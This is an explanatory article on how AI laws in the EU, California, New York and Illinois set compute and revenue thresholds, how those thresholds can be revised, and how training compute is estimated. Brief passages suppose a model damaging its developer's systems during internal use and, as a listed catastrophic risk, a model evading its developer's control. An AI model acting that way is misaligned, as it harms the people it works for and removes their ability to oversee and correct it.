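# Updatable Technical Standards and Tiered Thresholds in AI Regulation

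## How technical rules are written into law and kept current

An updatable technical standard is a legal requirement for how companies build, test or run something, with a procedure for revising it as the technology changes. Regulation of food safety, air pollution and nuclear power uses some version of this idea, and several governments have applied it to artificial intelligence since 2023. One common form is tiered thresholds, where the law sorts companies or products into classes by a measurable quantity, such as size or emissions, and puts heavier duties on the higher classes.

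Technical rules need a revision procedure because people want laws to be both predictable and current, and these aims conflict. A company planning a factory or a year-long software project wants to know beforehand what the law will require, and the simplest way to tell it is to write a number or a method into the text. But a number or method chosen today is based on today's engineering, and the legislature may not return to the subject for a decade. By then, the rule may cover ordinary products that worry nobody, or miss dangerous ones of a kind that did not exist when it was written.

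Technical rules for AI go out of date quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, advises lawmakers to plan for changing both the number in a requirement and, if necessary, what that number measures.

### Statutes, regulations and standards

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed, such as an Act of Congress or an Act of Parliament. Changing one takes another vote, which may fail, so legislatures tend to put the aims and main duties in the statute and leave the detail to a government agency. The agency then issues binding rules, or regulations, through a procedure called rulemaking. It typically publishes a draft, takes comments and issues a final text, and it must stay within the power the statute gave it.

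In Canada, most of the detailed federal rules, and most of the changes to them, came from rulemaking. *Legislative Summary of Bill S-2* (Kirkby, 2013) quotes figures from a federal manual showing some 450 statutes, at about 13,000 pages, and roughly 3,000 regulations, at over 30,000 pages. Departments submitted about 1,000 draft regulations a year, while Parliament enacted about 80 bills.

The European Union's AI Act is formally a "Regulation", but it works like a statute because the European Parliament and the Council (which represents the member governments) passed it together. One of the EU's counterparts to rulemaking is the delegated act, a binding measure by which the European Commission, the EU's executive, amends or supplements part of a law. The Commission may amend or supplement only non-essential elements this way, according to the Council's *Implementing and delegated acts*. EUR-Lex's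 *Non-legislative acts* adds that the parent law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. Within those limits, a delegated act can change a number in the text of the law itself without a new vote on the whole law.

Technical standards rank below regulations and set out in testable terms how to build, test or operate something, such as the load a ladder has to bear. Committees of engineers, companies and officials write most of them, under bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. A standard has no legal force until a law attaches consequences to it. In the EU, as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues explain in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a company that follows a standard from an officially appointed body gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities presume that it has complied with the law behind the standard.

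A code of practice is less binding because it is guidance on how to meet a legal duty, which a regulator writes or approves. Under Britain's Highway Code, for example, a driver who ignores a piece of advice does not commit an offence by that alone, but a court may count it against her.

A regulation can also adopt an outside standard by naming it, which makes the standard's contents bind companies as if the regulator had written them into the regulation. This is called incorporation by reference, and Kirkby distinguishes two forms. A static reference adopts the document as it stood on a particular date, while a dynamic reference takes in every later amendment automatically. Suppose a regulation requires cycle helmets to meet a standard from 2020, and in 2026 the standards committee adds a side-impact test. Under a static reference, shops can keep selling helmets that fail the new test until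 the regulator amends the regulation. Under a dynamic reference, helmets must pass the test once the new edition takes effect, so the committee has in practice changed the law. Countries differ on whether to allow dynamic references. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) restricts US agencies to the fixed edition, while the Government of Canada's *Incorporation by Reference in Regulations Act* (2015) permits both forms.

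### Rules and principles

Whoever writes a requirement also has to decide how specific to make it. Schuett and colleagues, who study this choice for AI, illustrate it with speed limits. A ban on driving faster than 70 miles per hour is a rule, which the driver can check on the speedometer and the police can check with a camera. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, so the driver has to work out what is reasonable in fog or outside a school, and someone has to judge afterwards whether she got it right. For an AI company, a rule might require testing each model for dangerous capabilities before release, while a principle might require "adequate safeguards".

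Rules have the advantage of certainty, and they are cheap to enforce because any dispute is mostly about facts. But whoever writes a rule must already know which behaviour reduces the risk. If they guess wrong, companies comply and the risk remains. Rules also fit individual cases badly (a 70 mph speed limit is needlessly low on an empty motorway at dawn and far too high on ice), and they can reward companies for passing a test rather than for being safe. Schuett and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and reduce their emissions only during them.

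A principle goes out of date more slowly than a detailed rule, because the meaning of a word like "adequate" can change without anyone amending the text. It also leaves companies to find good methods, and in AI they know more than their regulators do. But a company cannot be sure it has complied until a regulator or court has looked, so it may do too much or too little, depending on how cautious it is. Officials also get more discretion, which some will use unevenly.

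Most regimes combine principles with detailed rules, and the balance changes over time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants but moved toward principles from the 1990s on, because the requirements had proved burdensome and had not prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. For AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend the opposite order. Regulators would start mostly with principles, watch closely how companies carry them out, and turn them into rules as people learn what works.

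They acknowledge that their advice assumes developers are better placed than regulators to invent safety practices, and that a regulator can judge a company's practices more easily than it can write detailed rules of its own. But they also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, which under their own framework is a reason to prescribe behaviour or to supervise very heavily. The recommendation therefore depends strongly on supervision, and in 2024 they were still urging governments to build up the capacity for it.

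Updatable instruments are meant to avoid part of this trade-off. They work like the electronic speed-limit signs over some motorways. A driver can always read the current limit, and the road authority can lower it within minutes when traffic thickens. The rule stays exact but is easy to change. However, people can't be certain what it will require next year, which matters little to a driver but a good deal to a company with a two-year project.

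### Thresholds, best practice and permits

A threshold is a measurable line that triggers a legal duty for any model or company that crosses it. Bommasani and colleagues divide it into a quantity and a value to compare that quantity with. In US banking, the quantity is total assets and the value is $250 billion, and the Federal Reserve scrutinizes banks at or above that value more closely. Total assets are easy to measure and serve as a proxy for the damage a bank's failure would do, which is hard to measure. Several successive thresholds create tiers, each with its own duties. The authority updates such a scheme by changing the value or choosing a different quantity.

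A best-available-practice standard requires companies to match what the best performers in their industry already achieve. Japan's Top Runner programme works roughly this way for the energy use of household appliances. The government starts from the most efficient refrigerators on sale and sets a target that manufacturers must reach by a later year. When a manufacturer builds a more efficient refrigerator, the government can raise the next target.

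A permit is permission that an authority gives in advance for an activity, subject to conditions. One programme of the US Clean Air Act requires a permit for a chemical plant that could emit 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant; the threshold for most other kinds of facility is 250 tons. If a permit runs for a fixed term, the authority can tighten the conditions at each renewal.

Lawmakers can combine these instruments, as they did in the Clean Air Act programme. A threshold in tons of emissions determines which plants need the permit, and the permit requires those plants to use the "best available control technology".

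### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the current limit of capability, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, though each law defines the boundary differently. A law can impose duties at any stage of work on a model.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs an enormous body of text and computer code through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how the model learns to predict the next "token", a word or part of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights to make the next predictions slightly better. The model develops broad abilities this way, including some that the developer did not plan and may not notice at first.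 A law can regulate this stage by requiring the developer to notify a regulator before a large run or to assess the risks in advance.

A freshly pre-trained model is good at continuing a text but unreliable at following instructions, and later training changes that. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make highly rated behaviour more likely. The scores can come from people who compare two answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. This stage can greatly improve a model's skill in mathematics or programming. Developers also use it to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, so tests run before this stage may be a poor guide to the finished product.

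The next stage is internal use, when the developer's staff can use a working model before its public release to write software, run experiments or help build its successor. Duties that begin at release don't cover this period, even though someone could steal the weights or a model with access to the company's systems could damage them. Security requirements are the obvious duty to impose at this stage.

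Developers release models in two main ways. They can offer a model through a chatbot or an API (a connection through which other companies' software sends it requests), which keeps the weights on computers they control and lets them watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Or they can publish the weights for anyone to download, after which they cannot take them back. In both cases the risk may change after release, because users discover abilities that the tests missed or find techniques that add new ones. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want developers' duties to continue after release, including repeating their risk assessments when significant new information turns up.

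### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s, or operations per second, is a measure of a chip's speed.

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set one of 10^26. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take more than 300 years to reach the EU threshold, while ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take less than twelve days.

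Training compute appeals to lawmakers in large part because a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data. Developers often make this estimate anyway for budgeting. Test results on what a model can do are available only once there is a model, and user numbers only after release. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a law can hardly govern how a developer handles its training data if the developer learns only after release that the law covers it.

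However, compute is an indirect measure of what lawmakers care about. Schuett and colleagues call it only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves only a proxy for risk. They therefore treat a compute threshold as a first filter. A developer above the threshold must carry out an extensive risk assessment, which determines whether further duties apply.

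## The AI laws in force and how each can be changed

By late 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws for the most capable AI models, although the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. All four use training compute to decide which models they cover. In the EU, the Commission can change the main compute threshold by delegated act. In the three states, only the legislature can change the threshold, after receiving an agency's annual report. In a separate, voluntary US federal scheme, the director of an intelligence agency decides which models are covered.

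The compute thresholds in these laws are far apart. If ten thousand chips could reach the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP in under twelve days, they would reach its lower threshold of 10^23 in under three hours and the American states' threshold of 10^26 in almost four months.

### The EU AI Act

The Act's rules for "general-purpose AI models" have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. Companies have no way to measure "significant generality", so the Commission published guidelines in July 2025 that set a numerical threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

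This threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't meet the definition even if its training used ten times as much compute, while a model below the threshold can meet it if its abilities are broad enough. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a smaller variant of a larger model also counts if the larger one met the test. The Commission can replace its guidelines without asking Parliament or the Council, but guidelines cannot change the definition in the Act, which the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret.

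A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The first two duties do not apply to a model released under a free and open-source licence, unless the model is in the higher tier.

That higher tier is for models "with systemic risk". Its duties are in addition to the basic ones, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The company must evaluate the model, including by having people try to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. It can show that it meets these duties by following the EU's Code of Practice. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,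 whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the text as of 27 July 2026, gives two routes into the higher tier. The first is for models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This is a relative threshold, so it rises as the best models improve. It is also hard to apply, because it requires testing a model and comparing it with competing models. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a figure that stays fixed until someone changes it.

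A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model's training compute crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The deadline can therefore fall before training ends. The law firm Pinsent Masons cites the Act's explanation that companies plan and allocate compute in advance, so they should know beforehand that a model will cross the threshold.

The company can send arguments against the presumption along with its notification. Suppose it used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that lags well behind the best ones. It could submit test results and argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* states that the Commission must reject arguments that lack enough support, and the model then stays in the higher tier.

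The second route is a decision by the Commission, which can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can do this to a model below 10^25. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for the decision:

- the number of parameters, or weights
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or a stand-in such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
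- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

A company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and only with new reasons.

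The Commission can use delegated acts to amend the thresholds in Article 51, add benchmarks and indicators, update the criteria in Annex XIII, and revise the annexes that list what the documentation must contain. Changing the higher tier's duties takes a new law because they are in the body of the Act. Article 51 clearly lets the Commission replace 10^25 with another value. It is less clear that the Commission could replace compute with a different quantity, since a delegated act can change only non-essential elements and the article's wording is about amending thresholds and supplementing indicators.

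Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, then adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council. Each has three months to object and can extend that period by three more. Either can block the change but not rewrite it. If neither objects, the new number binds companies throughout the EU. The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

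Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" adopt such acts "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. This duty has no deadline, and the Commission itself judges when a change is necessary. The July 2026 text still had the 10^25 threshold.

### Two American predecessors

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered American policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and this one relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies that trained a model above the threshold had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model's weights, and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand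 times lower, at 10^23.

Both numbers applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting, which the order required the Secretary to do and to update regularly. The department proposed a rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day in office. Because an executive order needs no vote, a president can issue one quickly and a successor can cancel it just as quickly.

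California's legislature passed a much more demanding bill, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down completely, take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, and hire an outside auditor every year.

From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute threshold each year by regulation, but the cost threshold would have stayed in the statute. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold to any level without covering a model that cost $20 million. None of the later state laws has used this method of delegating a number while limiting what the agency can do with it.

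Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators responded partly by writing bills that focused more on transparency and less on liability.

### California's SB 53

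Newsom signed the successor, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has therefore trained a frontier model, even though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

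A frontier developer is a company that has used, or intends to use, that much compute on a model. Because the definition includes intent, a company is covered when it starts a large training run. A start-up that makes small adjustments to someone else's model is probably not covered, because it has not used the compute itself.

All frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a model, with facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it puts lives at imminent risk. They must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report dangers.

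The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must be one of the kinds the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

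The higher tier covers "large" frontier developers, those whose revenues, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory whose parent company has revenues above that amount is therefore in the higher tier from the start. An independent laboratory with revenues of $300 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027 moves up on 1 January 2028 without anyone amending the law.

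A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it assesses and controls catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside evaluators, and risks from the company's internal use of its models. The developer must also include a summary of its risk assessments in each release report, and normally send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months.

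These frameworks can change much faster than the statute. Each developer sets its own capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, and decides what precautions to take when a model crosses one. It must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law does not forbid a developer to weaken its framework, but the developer must keep each commitment for as long as it is in the document, or the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This penalty applies only to large developers. Smaller developers also have duties under the law but face no fine for neglecting them.

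The state's own procedure for revising the thresholds is slower. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* gives the department five things to take into account:

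1. similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations, with a duty to align with a federal legal definition where that fits the purposes of the California law
2. the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
3. how early a developer can tell whether the law will cover it, ideally before training
4. how simple it is to tell
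5. whether outsiders can verify the answer

The last three criteria favour compute and revenue thresholds over a capability threshold, because a company can calculate its compute and revenue in advance and an outsider can roughly check them. But the department must also keep the definitions in line with technological developments, which could favour a capability threshold. Lawmakers acknowledged in the act's findings that models behind the frontier may also need further legislation in the future.

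The California Department of Technology's recommendations go to the legislature, which is free to ignore them. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power before passing the bill. The legislature took only part of the advice from Bommasani and colleagues to plan for revision. It scheduled reviews but kept every decision for itself. The department collected public comments for its first report until 1 June 2026. If legislators acted on that report in their 2027 session, an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028.

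### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally defined large developers by their spending on compute. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, adopted California's $500 million revenue test instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

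The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. The main duties also match, though developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. The act exempts accredited universities in New York for academic research.

New York also added a rule that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, which it renews every two years. The statement covers matters like ownership, addresses and contact people. Although the requirement resembles a permit, the act attaches no safety conditions to it. Large developers also share the cost of the new office that administers the act, inside the state's Department of Financial Services.

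That office has a rulemaking power that no California agency has under SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, highlights this power as one of the act's main features. The office may adopt regulations to implement the act, and may consider extra reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. For example, it could require developers to publish more information after an incident.

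But the section that grants this power does not mention the definitions. An agency must stay within its statute, so a general power to "implement" a law that specifies 10^26 and $500 million is a weak basis for replacing those numbers. The office must report every year from 1 January 2028 and include any "recommended updates" to the act. New York's officials can thus require covered companies to disclose more, but the legislature still decides which companies the act covers.

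### Illinois' SB 315

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. He signed it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The thresholds are again 10^26 operations and $500 million. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit start on 1 January 2028.

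The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly audit of large developers, which is new in American state law. The developer must hire an outside auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report on the company's internal controls and any material departures from the act's requirements. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

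The audit has two limits. No agency approves the auditors in advance, so the developer chooses its own from among those that meet the conditions. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the act about frameworks and release reports. This mostly means checking whether the developer has done what its own framework promises, so one with a modest framework could pass every year.

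Illinois's SB 315 has the same revision provisions as New York's law, except that it does not give its agency a general rulemaking power over the framework and audit duties. From 1 January 2029, the state's emergency management agency must publish a yearly report with "recommended updates to this Act, if any". An earlier, separate bill with the same title, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), would have required the state's technology department to review the definitions and standards specifically. SB 315 has no such requirement, so the agency could publish its report without discussing the 10^26 threshold.

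The agency can, however, let developers follow federal rules instead of state ones. It must designate federal laws or guidance that are at least substantially equivalent to the Illinois requirements on incident reporting and independent audits, and a developer that follows a designated document counts as complying with the whole Illinois act. California and New York allow something similar, but only for incident reporting. In those two states, the agency must also withdraw the designation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions, for example because the federal government has weakened it.

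The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws. In it, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That description fits the frameworks, which developers can rewrite as they learn. But the compute threshold is a prescriptive rule, and all three states put it in the part of the law that is hardest to change.

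### The federal order of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gives federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the point at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic intelligence and cyber defence, makes that determination after consulting other officials. The order uses a capability threshold, not a compute threshold. It considers only cyber capabilities, so a model could be dangerously good at biology without being covered.

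The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. It can help choose which partners get early access, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for AI models, so a company that crosses the threshold has no binding duty under it.

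Since the process is classified, the NSA director can presumably move the threshold without publishing a draft or taking comments. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, notes that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" and seems to leave the definition to the classified process, which makes it hard for developers to know whether their models are covered. Developers can ask about a particular model, and the government may share its assessments, but outsiders cannot check them. The arrangement would do badly on most of the tests California set for its own definitions.

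### The rules side by side

The table includes the two earlier American schemes because each would have given an agency a power over the compute threshold that the current state laws do not grant.

| Law | Trigger | Basic duties | Extra duties in the higher tier | Who can change the trigger, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model, indicatively above 10^23 FLOP; higher tier presumed above 10^25 or by designation | Documentation, information for businesses building on the model, copyright policy, training summary | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | The Commission, by delegated act "when necessary"; Parliament or the Council can block it |
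| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; higher tier above $500 million revenue | Release report, incident report within 15 days | Framework, risk summaries, regular reports on internal use | The legislature, by statute; yearly recommendation, the first due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Release report, incident report within 72 hours | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | The legislature, by statute; yearly report from 1 January 2028 |
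| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Release report, incident report within 72 hours | As in California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and, from 2028, a yearly audit | The legislature, by statute; yearly report from 1 January 2029 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Advanced cyber capabilities, by classified test | None; early government access is voluntary | No higher tier | The NSA director, through a classified process with no fixed timetable |
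| Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Reports on training, security and safety tests | No higher tier | The Secretary of Commerce, through regular updates |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million training cost | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, reasonable care, yearly audit | No higher tier | A state agency, by yearly regulation from 2027, for the compute number only |

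### Changes from Washington

Congress could override all three state laws at once, because a valid federal statute prevails over state law where the two conflict or where Congress intends only federal law to govern the subject. SB 53 includes a clause under which it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026), it would apply the states' approach to frontier models nationwide and block certain state laws on AI development for three years, but leave much of the existing state legislation in place. President Trump has also issued an executive order aimed at stopping state AI laws, but it had not displaced the states' frontier-model laws when that article appeared.

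A federal law along these lines might not change the duties much. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a consensus forming around safety frameworks that developers must publish and put into practice, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A federal law could have more effect on who revises the thresholds. At present, a state that finds 10^26 out of date can amend its own law without waiting for the others, but a federal statute that pre-empted state laws would leave that decision to Congress or an agency it chose.

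## The case for a compute threshold that is revised regularly

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the fullest defence of compute thresholds. They concede that training compute is a very crude proxy for risk, but defend it because a law needs an easy way to pick out a few models early, and they think every other measure does that worse. They also expect any specific threshold to go out of date, so they want regulators to keep revising it.

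### The filter argument

The link between compute and risk has three steps. More compute tends to lower a model's "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts its data, in regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more harm, because people can misuse them for more things and because more people rely on them. None of these steps is reliable. Some abilities appear suddenly, performance on a few tasks gets worse with scale, and the harm also depends on how many people want to cause it and how well society can defend itself.

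Like Schuett and colleagues, Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute only as a first filter. For example, if two companies each train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, both notify the regulator, protect the weights and run tests. If one company finds that its model gives real help with making a pathogen, it has to add safeguards before release. If the other finds that its model does not, it may drop the precautions it took.

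EU law already treats large websites in a similar way. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks it creates, though its size doesn't prove that it does harm. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the same two-stage system for AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns against using compute alone to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

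The main advantage of compute as a filter is that a developer knows how much a training run will use before it starts, and so can secure its computers in time. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that if a government waits for test results, someone may already have stolen the model.

Compute is also harder to manipulate than test results. A developer can make a model do badly on a test while keeping the ability that the test is meant to detect, but if it cuts training compute and keeps the same methods, it normally gets a weaker model.

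In principle, outsiders can check the figure too, since a company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or designs. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU and the US have relied on figures that developers report themselves, and neither has yet set up an independent technical way to verify them.

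Finally, a compute threshold spares small developers, because training runs large enough to reach it are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, assuming a rather optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for a leading chip and excluding staff and earlier experiments. A company that can pay for the larger run can probably also pay for some testing. Belfield adds that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year, so the regulator's workload stays small.

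### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations.

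Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This model is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well below California's 10^26. The result would be the same for a "mixture-of-experts" model that had a trillion parameters but used only 200 billion of them for any one token.

In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) accepts both this formula and a hardware-based method, in which the developer multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. For example, the Commission estimates that training a model for 370,000 chip-hours, on chips assumed to run at 50% of their top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

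The last factor, utilisation, can vary a lot within one project. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies the Commission's hardware method to each stage of training. It estimates a utilisation of 85% for continued pre-training, but only 35% for the first stage of reinforcement learning. An hour on the same chips therefore adds less than half as much compute in that reinforcement learning stage as in continued pre-training. A regulator who knows only the chip-hours could be badly wrong about the FLOP.

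The European Commission lets developers estimate training compute with any method they judge accurate to within 30%. That margin doesn't matter for the model in the example, because its true figure would be between about 1.7 and 3.1 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. But a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 might have used slightly more than 10^25.

### What an accounting rule must settle

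The formula covers one pass of training on a given body of text. Developers do much more than that, and whether the law covers a model near the threshold depends on which activities count. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions.

**Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.** In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much and measuring it again for every new version would be a nuisance. They knew that such later work could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in pre-training compute would, but they wanted regulators to allow for this by setting the threshold lower.

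The 2024 advice was soon out of date. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research service that Heim co-wrote, recommends counting by default all computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, its total under this rule is twice what it would be under the 2024 advice, which doesn't count reinforcement learning.

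Even then, someone has to decide which compute counts as part of reinforcement learning. *Thomson* counts 32 extra chips that ran only to score the model's answers. The Commission exempts the compute for *training* a scoring model, but its list of exemptions doesn't mention the compute for running one.

Many developers train models on text generated by another model, known as synthetic data. Suppose a model with 200 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best trillion. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating them all uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission counts all of this compute, including the share spent on the nine trillion discarded tokens, because the developer needed them to find the good ones. However, nobody has to count the compute used to produce publicly accessible data.

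Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, also exempt open resources, but they note that a developer could exploit the exemption by publishing a half-finished part of its own project and then using it without counting it. They suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer itself released in, for example, the six months before the project began.

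Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 3 × 10^24 of its own. Under the EU's indicative test, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. This company used three-eighths, so it would take on those duties. The Commission also counts the compute behind reused weights, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the new model is above the EU's threshold. If the open model came from someone else, Casper and colleagues would count only the added 3 × 10^24.

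In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher" model. Suppose training the teacher took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and training the student took 5 × 10^24, including the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs. The Commission doesn't count the teacher's training, so the student falls below the EU's threshold. Casper and colleagues would count it if the same developer built both models, which would put the student above even California's higher threshold.

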